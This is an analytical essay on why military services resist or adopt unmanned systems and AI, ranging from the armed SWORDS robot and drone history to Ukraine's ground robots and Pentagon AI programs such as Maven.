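The alternative to a bomb-disposal robot was often a person walking up to the bomb. If the robot failed, the unit lost a machine and some time, but its people were no worse off. A loose wire that was only a nuisance in an ordinary Talon could be dangerous in one with a machine gun. Soldiers also saw the unarmed robots survive hard use. A roadside bomb once blew a Talon off a vehicle and into a river, and its operators drove it out using a control unit full of shrapnel holes. SWORDS, the armed Talon, was kept behind sandbags and had no chance to earn a similar reputation.

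The Pentagon had favored protective jobs for ground robots long before SWORDS. In *An Analysis of the First Fifteen Years of the Department of Defense*, McMillan and McPhee (2014) examined the Pentagon's plans from 1991 to 2004 and concluded that it developed these robots to protect troops more than for any other purpose.

Shay thought the military should not arm its robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, even if they worked properly. A soldier looking through a robot's camera sees less than a soldier on the spot, and in a town the operator has to stay within a few dozen yards because buildings block the radio signal. The operator therefore has to watch both the screen and his surroundings for danger, and is more likely to shoot a civilian by mistake. Shay also argued that sending an armed machine into someone's home would turn people against the Americans, and that soldiers have a professional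 duty to accept some risk.

Supporters of armed robots often pointed to the Predator, but Shay replied that the Predator could reach targets in places where the United States had no troops. An armed ground robot always has soldiers close by who could shoot instead. This is a strong argument against using the robots to search houses, but a weaker one against using them to guard a base, where a remotely controlled gun would let a soldier stay under cover and take longer to decide whether to fire. In both cases the objection is mainly about military value, so it isn't resistance.

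### How reliable would be reliable enough?

Fahey said of SWORDS, "Everybody lost confidence in it." Whether that loss of confidence was justified depends on how often a commander could accept an armed robot moving by itself near friendly troops.

The two robots in the 2006 results ran for a total of 1,111 hours. Even if neither made an uncommanded movement in that time, the test could not have ruled out a rate of one every 370 hours. This figure comes from a common statistical rule that divides three by the hours without a failure to find the highest plausible rate at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, three robots working eight hours a day would make an uncommanded movement about every 15 days. With the 80 extra robots, there would be almost two a day.

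Most of those movements would have hurt no one, because the gun couldn't fire without the operator. The main danger was that a robot would move while the operator was firing. If each of the 83 robots fired for one minute in every eight-hour day, the whole force would fire for about 505 hours a year. If commanders would accept one uncommanded movement during firing per year across the force, they could accept one per 505 hours of operation. To show that the robots were that reliable, testers would need about 1,500 hours without an uncommanded movement, which ten robots could complete in roughly three weeks.

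The answer depends heavily on these assumptions. Recoil might shake a bad connection loose, making a movement more likely during firing, and a commander might reasonably demand a much lower risk. But a commander who accepted only one movement of any kind per year would need more than 700,000 hours of testing, which is impractical. Commanders also tolerate some accidents with soldiers' own rifles, so demanding none from a robot would be a double standard.

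On these figures, the commanders' distrust was reasonable in 2007, when there had been a recent malfunction and published results covered only about 1,100 hours of testing. It was much less reasonable for the Army to leave the question open, because a few more weeks of testing could have done much to settle it.

### What officers say they trust

In a more recent experiment on trust in military AI, described in *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the technology's precision, its independence from human control and the number of civilians killed. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature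 matters while the others vary.

The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), so 0.5 is neutral.

| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
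| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Used to protect troops | 0.66 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers were less hostile to AI than some of their written comments suggest. Even fully autonomous technology scored above neutral on average, and the average fell slightly below neutral only at the highest number of civilian deaths. Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. Trust did not clearly differ between technology operating on the ground, in the air or in space, which suggests that these officers had no special distrust of ground robots.

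One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95 percent accurate if no human could be held accountable for them. Close to friendly troops, 95 percent would be far too low, because if one strike in 20 goes wrong, the chance of at least one mistake passes 50 percent by the fourteenth strike.

In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) describe an earlier survey of people whose lives depended more directly on the answer: about 450 troops who call in air strikes or help to direct them. They ran the survey from 2014 to early 2015, before starting their history of unmanned weapons. Participants recruited other participants, so the sample may not represent everyone who does this work.

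The survey asked respondents to choose between crewed and unmanned aircraft in various situations. They tended to prefer crewed aircraft when friendly troops were under fire. Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. Better equipment wouldn't address the concern of some respondents, who wanted a pilot with "skin in the game", according to a quotation in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine.

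Jon Askonas and Colby Howard, also writing in War on the Rocks, objected that the respondents might have had little experience with drones. They were partly right, because on average only 20 percent of the aircraft that respondents had directed were unmanned. Respondents with an above-average share of drone experience liked drones slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.308). Preference for drones was roughly twice as high among respondents who had more contact than average with drone crews, but this result was not statistically significant either (p = 0.115). Neither finding shows that experience makes no difference, and the second is a good reason to try introducing ground troops to the crews who support them.

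CNAS (2018), a Washington research institute, replied that better drones could solve many of the problems, such as the narrow view from a drone's camera. Wider cameras should help with that, but the pilot still wouldn't share the troops' danger.

Surveys like these can show what makes people uneasy and which improvements might help, but not whether the unease is justified, and Macdonald and Schneider say they weren't trying to find out. The surveys also can't show what people will do. A soldier under fire may prefer a crewed plane but will probably take a drone if nothing else is available. "We may not like it, but unmanned is inevitable," one Marine told Macdonald and Schneider.

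Conversely, an officer who rates an AI system highly in a classroom may stop using it after one frightening mistake, and Lushenko acknowledges that the experiment didn't reproduce the stress of a crisis. Records of what troops requested when both kinds of aircraft were available would be better evidence than either survey.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army tried again with a much larger machine. In 2019 it began work on the Robotic Combat Vehicle, an unmanned armored vehicle planned in light, medium and heavy versions. It later settled on a common chassis, and four companies competed for the contract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*. Textron won, according to people familiar with the program cited in Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* (2025).

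Two months later, in May 2025, the Army stopped the program. IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* blames the program's complexity and rising cost, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army wanted to spend the money on other priorities. Distrust may have played a part, but the stated reasons look much more like those that ended the Aquila drone. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee that approves spending, called the decision "a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*.

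That August, eighteen years after SWORDS reached Iraq, the Army asked companies about a cheaper vehicle based on commercial designs, priced at no more than $650,000. It wanted prototypes for a "limited operational assessment", according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*.

### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine has adopted ground robots much faster. Its Defense Ministry counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots from January to November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) is the source of the October figure below.

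| Month in 2026 | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| May | 14,059 |
| August | 25,136 |
| October | 31,398 |
| November | 31,769 |

Units earn points for successful missions and can exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to exaggerate, though specialists check the results. The growth is too large to be mostly exaggeration. Ukraine has clearly adopted ground robots, as almost every brigade now has a company or battalion of them.

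Ukrainian units use ground robots mainly because Russian drones have made it extremely dangerous to drive or walk near the front. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that robots in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later. Ukrainian units also accept robot losses that would have ended many American programs. When one soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, the Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back.

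Ukraine may receive 50,000 ground robots in 2026, but manufacturers build them to different standards, which makes them hard to operate in large numbers, according to *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (Griessel, 2026). People also still steer most of them. One Ukrainian regiment did not make its first autonomous supply run, a 19-kilometer trip, until October 2026, according to *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (Militarnyi, 2026).

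Russia also uses ground robots on a large scale, although the numbers are uncertain. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, but its General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The higher figure may include robots that were only damaged or that Ukrainian drones hit more than once.

In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, only 2 percent of robot tasks are combat, while about 19 in 20 are supply or evacuation. If that combat share held across the army, Ukraine's robots would have carried out roughly 4,000 combat missions in the first eleven months of 2026, but the brigade is not typical because it has its own robot battalion.

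In July 2026 an unmanned boat landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot attacked Russian positions. No Ukrainian soldiers went ashore, so a gun that moved unexpectedly would not have endangered any of them. SWORDS was supposed to patrol and search buildings with American soldiers close by, which required much more trust.

Ukrainian units have driven, repaired and lost many unarmed robots, and this experience must make armed ones easier to use. But experience alone can't explain the difference, because the US Army also had thousands of unarmed robots in Iraq. American soldiers there could usually patrol on foot or in armored vehicles at a risk their commanders would accept, while near the front in Ukraine the risk is now often too high.

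## Testing the explanations against each other and against other countries

Ukraine's use of ground robots suggests that enough danger can overcome doubts like those that held back SWORDS. Yet American forces have also used drones in dangerous wars and then given them up. Four studies try to explain the broader American record. They agree on many of the facts but disagree about whether the services judged drones fairly and how much officers' beliefs mattered.

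### Ehrhard: heavy spending in secret

Ehrhard studied Air Force drone programs from about 1960 to 2000 and compared the pressures on them from outside the service, such as technology and arms control, with those from inside. He used declassified documents and interviews, mostly from his doctoral research on all the services. His main evidence that the Air Force took drones seriously is funding. He estimates that intelligence budgets paid for more than 40 percent of American drone investment in those years, double the share of the next largest contributor. The Air Force operated every major drone for spying on the Soviet Union and China and helped develop them all, so he thinks its contribution was arguably more than 60 percent.

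Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished* gave the Air Force an even higher share, two-thirds of all spending from 1954 to 2000, and took this as proof that fighter pilots hadn't resisted drones. The percentages don't support such a strong claim. If intelligence budgets supplied a little over 40 percent, twice as much as any other source, no service can have paid much more than 20 percent from its own budget. The higher figures for the Air Force include intelligence money that it never had to take from bombers or fighters.

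Secret money paid for the D-21, a drone Lockheed designed to photograph Chinese nuclear sites from 100,000 feet at four times the speed of sound. Industry insiders put the cost of the program, which produced 33 aircraft, at nearly $1.7 billion in 2010 dollars. All four spy flights, between November 1969 and March 1971, failed. One drone flew on past China until it ran out of fuel, probably over Siberia. Two completed their routes, but a parachute failed on one, and a Navy ship ran over the film package from the other. The fourth disappeared over China. A service that despised pilotless aircraft probably wouldn't have joined such a project, but it might have been less patient with the failures if it had been spending its own money.

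Better evidence comes from the 1990s, when General Fogleman, the chief of staff who won the Predator for the Air Force, personally ordered research money moved to the strike drone that became the X-45. Ehrhard's best argument against blaming pilots is that every service had a poor record before 1994, with only one drone each in operational use. If pilots' hostility had been the main obstacle, the Army, which pilots don't run, should have done better than the Air Force.

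Ehrhard had a job with the Air Force chief of staff, and the Air Force Association, which promotes the service, founded the institute that published his study. The phrase "urban legend" comes from the preface by Rebecca Grant, the institute's director. Ehrhard's own conclusion, that drones lacked both proven usefulness and a constituency, is milder. He also thinks a service will adopt a weapon only if it controls the weapon's development. The Predator is an awkward case for that view, because he concedes that the services would never have built it themselves. But he adds that it took a huge Air Force effort to make it dependable.

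### Lee: beliefs that conflict

Lee studied a single program, the Predator, in a 2016 doctoral dissertation and a later article. She argues that competing norms within the Air Force explain its "uneven and halting approach" to the drone. Lee wants to test culture as a cause, while many scholars treat it as something to interpret. The research she draws on describes an air force that loves new technology and hates losing aircrew, which should make drones attractive, but that also associates flying with heroism.

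Pilots' hostility alone can't explain why the Air Force fitted a laser to the Predator in 1999, took it off after a successful trial and then armed the same aircraft less than two years later. People from the same flying culture made all the main decisions, so the result depended on which of their beliefs prevailed at the time.

An explanation with several conflicting norms can fit almost any result. Love of technology can explain why the Air Force buys a drone, and love of flying can explain why it doesn't. To test such an explanation, a researcher would have to predict which belief will prevail under which conditions and then check the prediction on another aircraft, since one program in one service isn't enough.

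Lee works for RAND, which does much of the Air Force's outside research. She helped write RAND's 2016 study of innovation, which two Air Force generals sponsored and which puts less weight on beliefs. Grissom and colleagues conclude that the Air Force already had the Predator and understood the problem of hitting moving targets, but that its leaders had no regular way to identify new strategic problems and assign people to solve them. The researchers found the same weakness in close air support (bombing enemy troops near friendly ones), a skill the Air Force let decline between 1946 and 1951 even though the planes had pilots. So a service may neglect a drone for the same reason it neglects an unfashionable job for crewed aircraft.

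### Grant: usefulness and steady money

Grant examined five Air Force and five Navy drone programs from 1991 to 2015, ranging from the simple Pioneer to the stealthy X-47. He used documents and interviews to trace the decisions behind each program, and classed the outcome as rejection, weak adoption or strong adoption. He was a serving Air Force lieutenant colonel, which probably helped him reach people such as Fogleman and Michael Donley, a former Secretary of the Air Force.

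Grant found that whenever a service adopted a drone, the service had a gap in its capabilities, the technology was ready, and funding was consistent. A program's requirements always changed when its funding fell sharply for more than a year. His finding on money contradicts Stephen Rosen's view that it mattered less. Institutions, including Congress, industry and the services' own leaders, usually had the most influence. An urgent threat could outweigh them, but only for some months. Culture affected how fully a service embraced a drone once it had one.

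But steady funding is partly a result of a service's support, so it can't fully explain that support. Services protect the budgets of drones they like, and they can let funding for other drones lapse and then call those programs unaffordable. Grant also loosened one of his hypotheses. He first proposed that services adopt advanced drones when they face an outside threat that their existing forces can't handle. The evidence didn't fit, so he widened "threat" to include any gap or problem, which is much easier to find.

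The Pioneer is a difficult case for him. The Navy had good reason to be unhappy with it, since the original model had 363 accidents per 100,000 flying hours and a later one had 139, compared with an acceptable rate of 15 to 25. But the Navy removed it from its last ships in 2002 with no replacement ready. Grant attributes this partly to a lack of cultural commitment, which let the Navy tolerate going without one.

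Culture also plays a larger part in Grant's Navy interviews than in his overall conclusion. His interviewees broadly agreed that a bias toward crewed aircraft had shaped the Navy's decisions. Naval pilots receive grades for their carrier landings, and a drone that lands itself threatens a skill on which their reputations depend. Grant thinks such feelings strengthen or weaken a decision rather than cause it. He may be right, but it is hard to tell from his interviews whether they caused a decision or only strengthened or weakened it.

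### Schneider and MacDonald: advocates and beliefs

Schneider and MacDonald ask why the United States bought certain unmanned systems and neglected others, rather than why it chose unmanned systems over crewed ones, according to the publisher's summary at Schweitzer Online. Their definition of unmanned systems includes mines, torpedoes and missiles. They interviewed senior officials, including former defense secretary William Perry, and studied over a century of military writings.

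In their account, two beliefs did most to shape the American arsenal. One was that technology periodically transforms war and rewards whoever exploits it first. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, spread this belief for decades. In the 1980s his office translated Soviet research on automation, and he cultivated young officers and civilians who later reached high positions. The other belief, which grew out of Vietnam, was that the public wouldn't support a war with many American casualties. Advocates used such beliefs to win money for particular weapons when a war or a political upheaval gave them the chance. Each service then adopted the weapons that fit its identity.

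The wars after 2001 favored precise aircraft that could watch a target for hours without risking a pilot, which helps explain why the United States had many Predators and Reapers but few cheap, expendable drones of the kind Ukraine needed after 2022. Schneider and MacDonald also think the Air Force, though run by fighter pilots, took on so many drones because it felt insecure as an independent service and wanted to keep missions from going elsewhere. Its attempt in 2007 to take charge of the Army's larger drones fits this explanation.

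Reviewers of Schneider and MacDonald's book admired the research but had doubts about the argument. In *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, an Air Force journal, Wes Hutto found the book's chain of causes ambiguous. The book credits advocates, but their ideas seem to succeed only when a war favors them, so the wars may be the main cause. Carl Rhodes, who spent 25 years at RAND, reviewed the book for the Australian Army and wanted more about what commanders needed. The Predator wasn't especially advanced, but it could stay over a target longer than a crewed plane. Rhodes also caught a factual error about which aircraft the Serbs shot down over Bosnia in 1995, though it doesn't affect the argument.

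Robert Coventry, a defense-technology entrepreneur, raises a more serious objection in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence (2026). He points out that the book says almost nothing about the CIA, although the agency flew the Predator's predecessor over Bosnia. If a service's identity determines which drones it accepts, an agency with a different identity is the obvious comparison. The CIA's record gives the theory mixed support, since the agency adopted drones quickly but over the objections of some of its own managers.

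### The American cases side by side

The table below rates the six causes of resistance in seven American cases. "Main" means good evidence connects the cause to the outcome, and "minor" means the cause contributed or probably contributed. These ratings are judgments, and a reader could reasonably move several of them by one step.

| Case | Working alternative | No constituency | Money | Careers and identity | Rivalry | Distrust |
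|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDR-1, ended 1944 | Main | – | Minor | Minor | – | – |
| DASH, off ships by 1971 | Minor | Main | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Lightning Bug, unit disbanded 1979 | Minor | Main | Main | – | Minor | – |
| Aquila, abandoned late 1980s | – | – | Main | – | – | – |
| Predator, slow growth until 2007 | – | Minor | Main | Main | Helped adoption | – |
| SWORDS, sidelined 2007 | Minor | Minor | Minor | – | – | Main |
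| Carrier strike drone, dropped 2016 | Minor | Minor | Main | Minor | – | – |

Money played some part in all seven cases, which makes it the most common cause. It may not be the underlying one, because cost is the easiest objection for an official to raise about something he doesn't want. The careers and identity of pilots, the most popular explanation, are a main cause only for the Predator. But career systems work slowly. If ambitious officers avoid drones for 20 years, few senior officers will be left to defend them, and a historian will see a lack of support for drones rather than opposition from pilots.

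The next table applies the four studies' reasoning to the same cases, including some the studies don't cover. "Yes" means the study's reasoning would have led one to expect the outcome.

| Case | Ehrhard | Lee | Grant | Schneider and MacDonald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDR-1 | Yes | Outside its scope | Yes | Partly |
| DASH | Yes | Outside its scope | Yes | Partly |
| Lightning Bug | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
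| Aquila | No | Outside its scope | Yes | No |
| Predator | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| SWORDS | Partly | Outside its scope | Yes | No |
| Carrier strike drone | Partly | Outside its scope | Partly | Yes |

Ehrhard's account explains Aquila poorly, because the program had the Army's backing for most of its life and failed because the Army demanded too much of it. Schneider and MacDonald have trouble explaining the Lightning Bug. If Vietnam taught American leaders to put avoiding casualties ahead of almost everything else, the Air Force had good reason to keep its only drone group, yet it disbanded the group in 1979. They could answer that the Air Force's identity as a flying service was stronger than the lesson. SWORDS poses a similar problem, since a casualty-averse army should want a robot that enters a building ahead of soldiers.

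Grant's account fits the most cases, partly because it has three ways to explain a rejection. It holds that a drone needs a gap to fill, ready technology and steady funding, so the absence of any one is enough. The account would be wrong if a service adopted a drone without one of these things, or refused a drone that had them all. The Predator comes close to both. The Air Force took it over when Pentagon testers still found it deficient in reliability and pilot training. The Air Force later put the drone's lasers in storage, although they worked, filled a gap and were already paid for.

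Seven cases are too few to separate six causes rigorously, since there would be 64 possible combinations even if each cause were simply present or absent. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Grant asks why the services turned down the most capable drones, but he leaves out two secret stealthy aircraft, the RQ-170 and RQ-180, because he expected trouble getting information about them. In January 1999, the Pentagon cancelled the stealthy DarkStar, which had crashed on its second flight. Within weeks Whitten Peters, the acting Secretary of the Air Force, said that a classified project could "fill the niche". Some of what looks like resistance to stealthy drones may therefore have been a preference for a secret one.

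Much of the history also depends on participants' memories. Fogleman told one interviewer that the Army wasn't passionate about the Predator. But he told Ehrhard that if the Army got the drone, "they would just screw it up". Ehrhard lists competition with the Army among Fogleman's reasons for acting. Both statements could be true, but they give different impressions of how much the rivalry mattered.

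### Israel's early start

In 1968 Shabtai Brill, an Israeli intelligence officer, wanted to observe the Egyptian army across the border without sending people on risky secret missions. He got the idea from a newsreel about an American boy who had received a remote-controlled airplane for his bar mitzvah, according to Mosaic's *How the Israeli Military Used Toy Airplanes to Revolutionize Warfare* (2016). Brill found an officer at air force headquarters, Shlomo Barak, who flew such planes at weekends. *The birth of the drone* (Katz, 2019) dates the first flight over Egyptian positions to 7 July 1969. The plane photographed the far side of the Suez Canal with an onboard camera.

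The air force soon had its own reason to be interested in drones. Late in the 1969–70 war with Egypt, Soviet-made missiles and guns shot down several of its fighters and attack planes. *An Historical Analysis of Israeli Drone Use, 1971-2014* traces Israel's drones to a search for ways to collect intelligence without risking pilots. Israel secretly bought 12 Firebees, the American drone from which the Lightning Bug was developed, and had a drone squadron operating by 1971.

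Even then, adoption wasn't automatic. A former officer recalls in *Airpower in 20th Century* that the squadron could easily have been forgotten at its remote base in the Sinai. He describes an indifferent command rather than open opposition. In October 1971 he moved to the air force's Operations Division, where he says he persuaded colleagues to give the drones a fair share of reconnaissance missions. He adds that other officers who believed in drones later rose to posts with more influence over planning. Rosen's theory would predict both steps, though the officer is describing his own success.

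Israel lost about 100 aircraft in the October 1973 war, many of them to missiles. It used drones for reconnaissance and as decoys to make Egyptian crews waste their missiles. The decoys probably drew a good deal of fire, but how much they contributed to the fighting is hard to measure. NOVA's *Firebee 1241 (Israel)* reports that the Egyptians fired their entire stock of 43 missiles at Firebees, which evaded 32 and destroyed the other 11 with anti-radar missiles. This can't be right, because Egypt's belt of missile batteries along the canal had far more than 43 missiles, and an anti-radar missile homes in on a radar station rather than a missile in flight.

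After the war, Israeli companies built small, slow drones that sent live television pictures to the ground. In June 1982 Israel used them in Lebanon to watch Syrian missile batteries, while decoys tricked the Syrians into switching on their radars. The Israeli air force then destroyed most of the 19 batteries in one afternoon. Drones also showed army commanders where Syrian and Palestinian units were moving.

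Pilots have led Israel's air force since the 1950s, yet it adopted drones decades before most others, which is hard to explain if pilots' power decides whether an air force adopts them. Israel Hayom's *Buzz of Israel's drones resonates throughout region* reports that its drone squadrons recruited some members from model-aircraft clubs, so the air force was willing to look beyond its pilots for drone operators. The idea of using drones also came from military intelligence, which had no aircraft to protect. That fits DeVore's argument about outside rivals, although nothing suggests that Brill was trying to take work from the air force.

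### Ukraine's unmanned service and Russia's answer

Ukraine's drone units began largely outside the regular military. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, volunteers formed a group, Aerorozvidka ("aerial reconnaissance"), that built drones for troops in the east. The armed forces took the group in as a unit, but the defense ministry lost interest when the fighting eased and closed it, even though the war continued. The ministry revived the unit only in 2021, when Russian troops were gathering at the border.

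Ukraine used drones on a much larger scale after the full invasion of February 2022. Volunteers, private companies and the government's digital ministry supplied small commercial drones, and soldiers learned to drop grenades from them or fly them into vehicles. During the winter of 2023–24, American aid stalled and artillery shells ran short, so Ukrainian units used explosive drones instead. These drones had a shorter range than artillery and couldn't fly in all weather, but Ukraine could make them at home.

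On 6 February 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which had a commander by June. Ukraine already had plenty of drones and operators, but they were scattered among brigades that trained differently and bought different equipment. A separate branch could set standards, run schools and give operators a career. It could also have drained skilled people from the brigades that needed them, but the brigades kept their own drone units.

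Robert Brovdi, a grain trader before the war who had made his name by building up a drone unit, took over the new branch in June 2025. He reached the top little more than three years after the invasion, far faster than an American career drone pilot could expect to. The promotion path that Rosen considers essential can evidently be very short in a war for survival.

Russia was slower, despite having a much larger arms industry. After its war with Georgia in 2008 exposed how poor its drones were, it bought some from Israel. In the first years of the full war in Ukraine, its troops depended heavily on volunteers for small drones, and the status of drone operators could be precarious. In September 2024 two well-known operators died in an infantry assault. In a video recorded beforehand, they said their commander had broken up their drone team and sent its members to attack on foot. The case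 caused an outcry among Russian war bloggers, and the defense minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered an inquiry.

Belousov had already set up a drone center called Rubicon, whose teams hunted Ukrainian operators and supply vehicles. In December 2024, ten months after Zelensky's order, he announced plans for a separate branch of unmanned forces, and a Russian officer said in November 2025 that it had been formed. Moscow was responding to an enemy that had shown what such units could do. Rivalry mattered here, but it was rivalry between two countries at war, which the American accounts barely cover.

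### Germany's argument over armed drones

Germany leased unarmed Israeli Heron drones for its troops in Afghanistan from 2010 but didn't approve weapons for any drone until 2022. Britain, fighting in the same country, had armed Reapers there by 2008. The main opposition in Germany came from parliament, not from pilots. Many members feared that the country would drift into American-style targeted killings, although the defense ministry had wanted armed drones since the early 2010s.

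In 2018 the German parliament approved the lease of a larger drone, the Heron TP, which could carry weapons, but leased it without them. The Social Democrats, part of the governing coalition, again refused to arm it in December 2020, saying the country hadn't debated the question enough. They agreed in April 2022, about six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

A second German case had a more mundane cause. In 2013 the government gave up the Euro Hawk, a version of the American Global Hawk, because permission to fly it regularly in European airspace would have cost about as much as the more than €500 million already spent on it. Similar airspace rules had obstructed the US Air Force's Compass drones in the 1970s.

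Of the four American accounts, Schneider and MacDonald's comes closest to explaining Germany's delay in arming drones, because the delay came from beliefs about war. But in Germany those beliefs worked against armed drones, and politicians rather than soldiers held them. The roles were the reverse of those in theories where civilians push a reluctant military toward new weapons.

### Danger, size, pilots and price

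The size of an armed force may affect how easily an idea gets its first trial, but it doesn't predict what happens afterwards. Fewer people can object in a small force. Brill needed only to find the right officer at headquarters, which would have been much harder in the Pentagon. But Ukraine had several hundred thousand people under arms when it created its unmanned branch, and Germany's much smaller forces adopted drones much more slowly.

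Differences in pilots' institutional power don't explain the pattern either. They may have mattered in Ukraine, where the small drones belonged to ground units and took nothing away from the air force. But pilots dominated Israel's air force as much as America's, and in Germany it wasn't pilots who delayed armed drones.

Ukraine could field so many drones only because they were cheap, and cheap technology also let Brill try his idea without a development program. But the hobby drones used in Ukraine were on sale in every Western country before 2022, and few armies bought many of them. A low price makes a trial easier to approve and a loss easier to accept, but it doesn't give officers a reason to want drones.

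Danger explains the most, provided that crewed equipment can't do the job without losses or spending the military can't sustain. Israel couldn't easily replace pilots lost to missiles, and Ukraine had run short of shells. The US Navy was also in a dangerous war in 1944, but its carriers were winning. The US Air Force relied most on the Lightning Bug when its crewed planes couldn't do the job. Even Germany's politicians changed their minds only after a war had started nearby.

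Wartime adoption doesn't always last, though. Schneider noted in a discussion reported by the Hoover Institution, where she works, that wars have forced change but institutions tend to return to familiar practices in peacetime. The US Air Force did so after Vietnam, as did Ukraine, on a small scale, with Aerorozvidka. Israel kept its drones after 1973, probably because it expected to face the same missiles again on its own borders.

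Five countries are too few to prove any of this, and Israel and Ukraine are famous partly because their drones succeeded. Countries that faced similar danger but adopted few drones get less attention. Syria lost far more than Israel did in the air battles of 1982 and had strong reason to want drones like Israel's, but it never built a comparable force. It didn't have an electronics industry like Israel's, and facing danger wasn't enough to create one.

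## Which of these obstacles apply to military AI

Danger pushed Israel and Ukraine to adopt drones quickly. The United States has faced much less danger lately, although CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that it lost an F-15E fighter over Iran on 2 April 2026 and used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue the two crew members. The American push for military AI comes mainly from civilian leaders, who can order machines and set deadlines much faster than they can change what officers want.

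How much resistance military AI meets depends on which of three kinds it is. Staff software helps people sort intelligence, plan operations and write documents. Added autonomy gives an existing weapon a task its operator used to do, such as recognizing a target or navigating after an enemy jams the radio link. New unmanned vehicles are aircraft, boats and ground robots meant to do some of the work of crewed ones. These categories overlap, because new vehicles need software, and a program that recommends targets to a staff officer is close to one that chooses them. The ratings below are judgments based on evidence from 2025 and 2026.

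| Obstacle | Staff software | Added autonomy | New unmanned vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alternative | Weak | Moderate | Strong for large aircraft, weaker for small drones |
| No constituency | Weak | Strong | Moderate and shrinking |
| Money | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Careers | Weak | Moderate | Strong where a vehicle could replace a crew |
| Distrust | Moderate | Strong | Strong if armed |

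### Announcements, orders and use

Project Maven is the clearest case of adoption. The Pentagon started it in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and it wanted software to pick out vehicles and people. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, made mainly by Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staffs find targets. In May 2025, when Maven had more than 20,000 active users, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion. CSIS reports that Deputy Secretary Feinberg made Maven a program of record in March 2026, which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's plans and budget.

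General AI tools have spread even faster, but it is harder to tell how much they matter. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to about three million soldiers, civilians and contractors. It counted 1.1 million users by February 2026, but that includes anyone who tried the site once, so the figure doesn't show regular use.

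The unmanned vehicle programs have produced many more announcements than working units.

| Program | Money | Quantity and date |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | $8.9 billion planned for fiscal years 2025–2029 | 100 to 150 planned at first; two prototypes flew in 2025 |
| Replicator | About $1 billion over two years | Thousands promised by August 2025; hundreds delivered |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Replicator's successor | $225 million, then about $54 billion requested for fiscal year 2027 | – |
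| Drone Dominance Program | About $1 billion | More than 300,000 small attack drones planned over about two years, the first 30,000 by July 2026 |
| Navy's small unmanned boats | At least $160 million to one builder, BlackSea | Dozens a month in mid-2025 |

Replicator fell well short of its target even though Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced it herself and her office followed it closely. Its replacement is seeking far more money but has not yet shown that it can spend it well. The Drone Dominance Program is easier to carry out because it buys simple drones in four rounds and lets companies compete again before each one. But even 300,000 drones would not last long in a war like Ukraine's, where CSIS estimates that hundreds of thousands are used each month.

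In April 2025 Hegseth ordered the Army to field unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026 (Department of Defense (2025)). A division has well over 10,000 soldiers, so the Army could meet that order by giving each division a few drones and still be far from adoption. Fourteen months later, Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale".

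### Where the old way still works

Staff software is the easiest kind of military AI to start using because nobody has to give anything up to try it. An analyst can run Maven alongside older databases and go back to them if it fails. Trying a chatbot takes only an hour of someone's time, whereas the assault drones of 1944 needed aviators and airfields.

Military AI competes mainly with other software. According to CSIS, the Navy has Project Overmatch, the Air Force has its Advanced Battle Management System, and the Army started another command program in July 2025 although it already had a Maven contract. These systems all try to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The services' resistance is therefore mostly a preference for their own versions of AI. Even so, software meant to connect the services is much less useful if each uses a different product.

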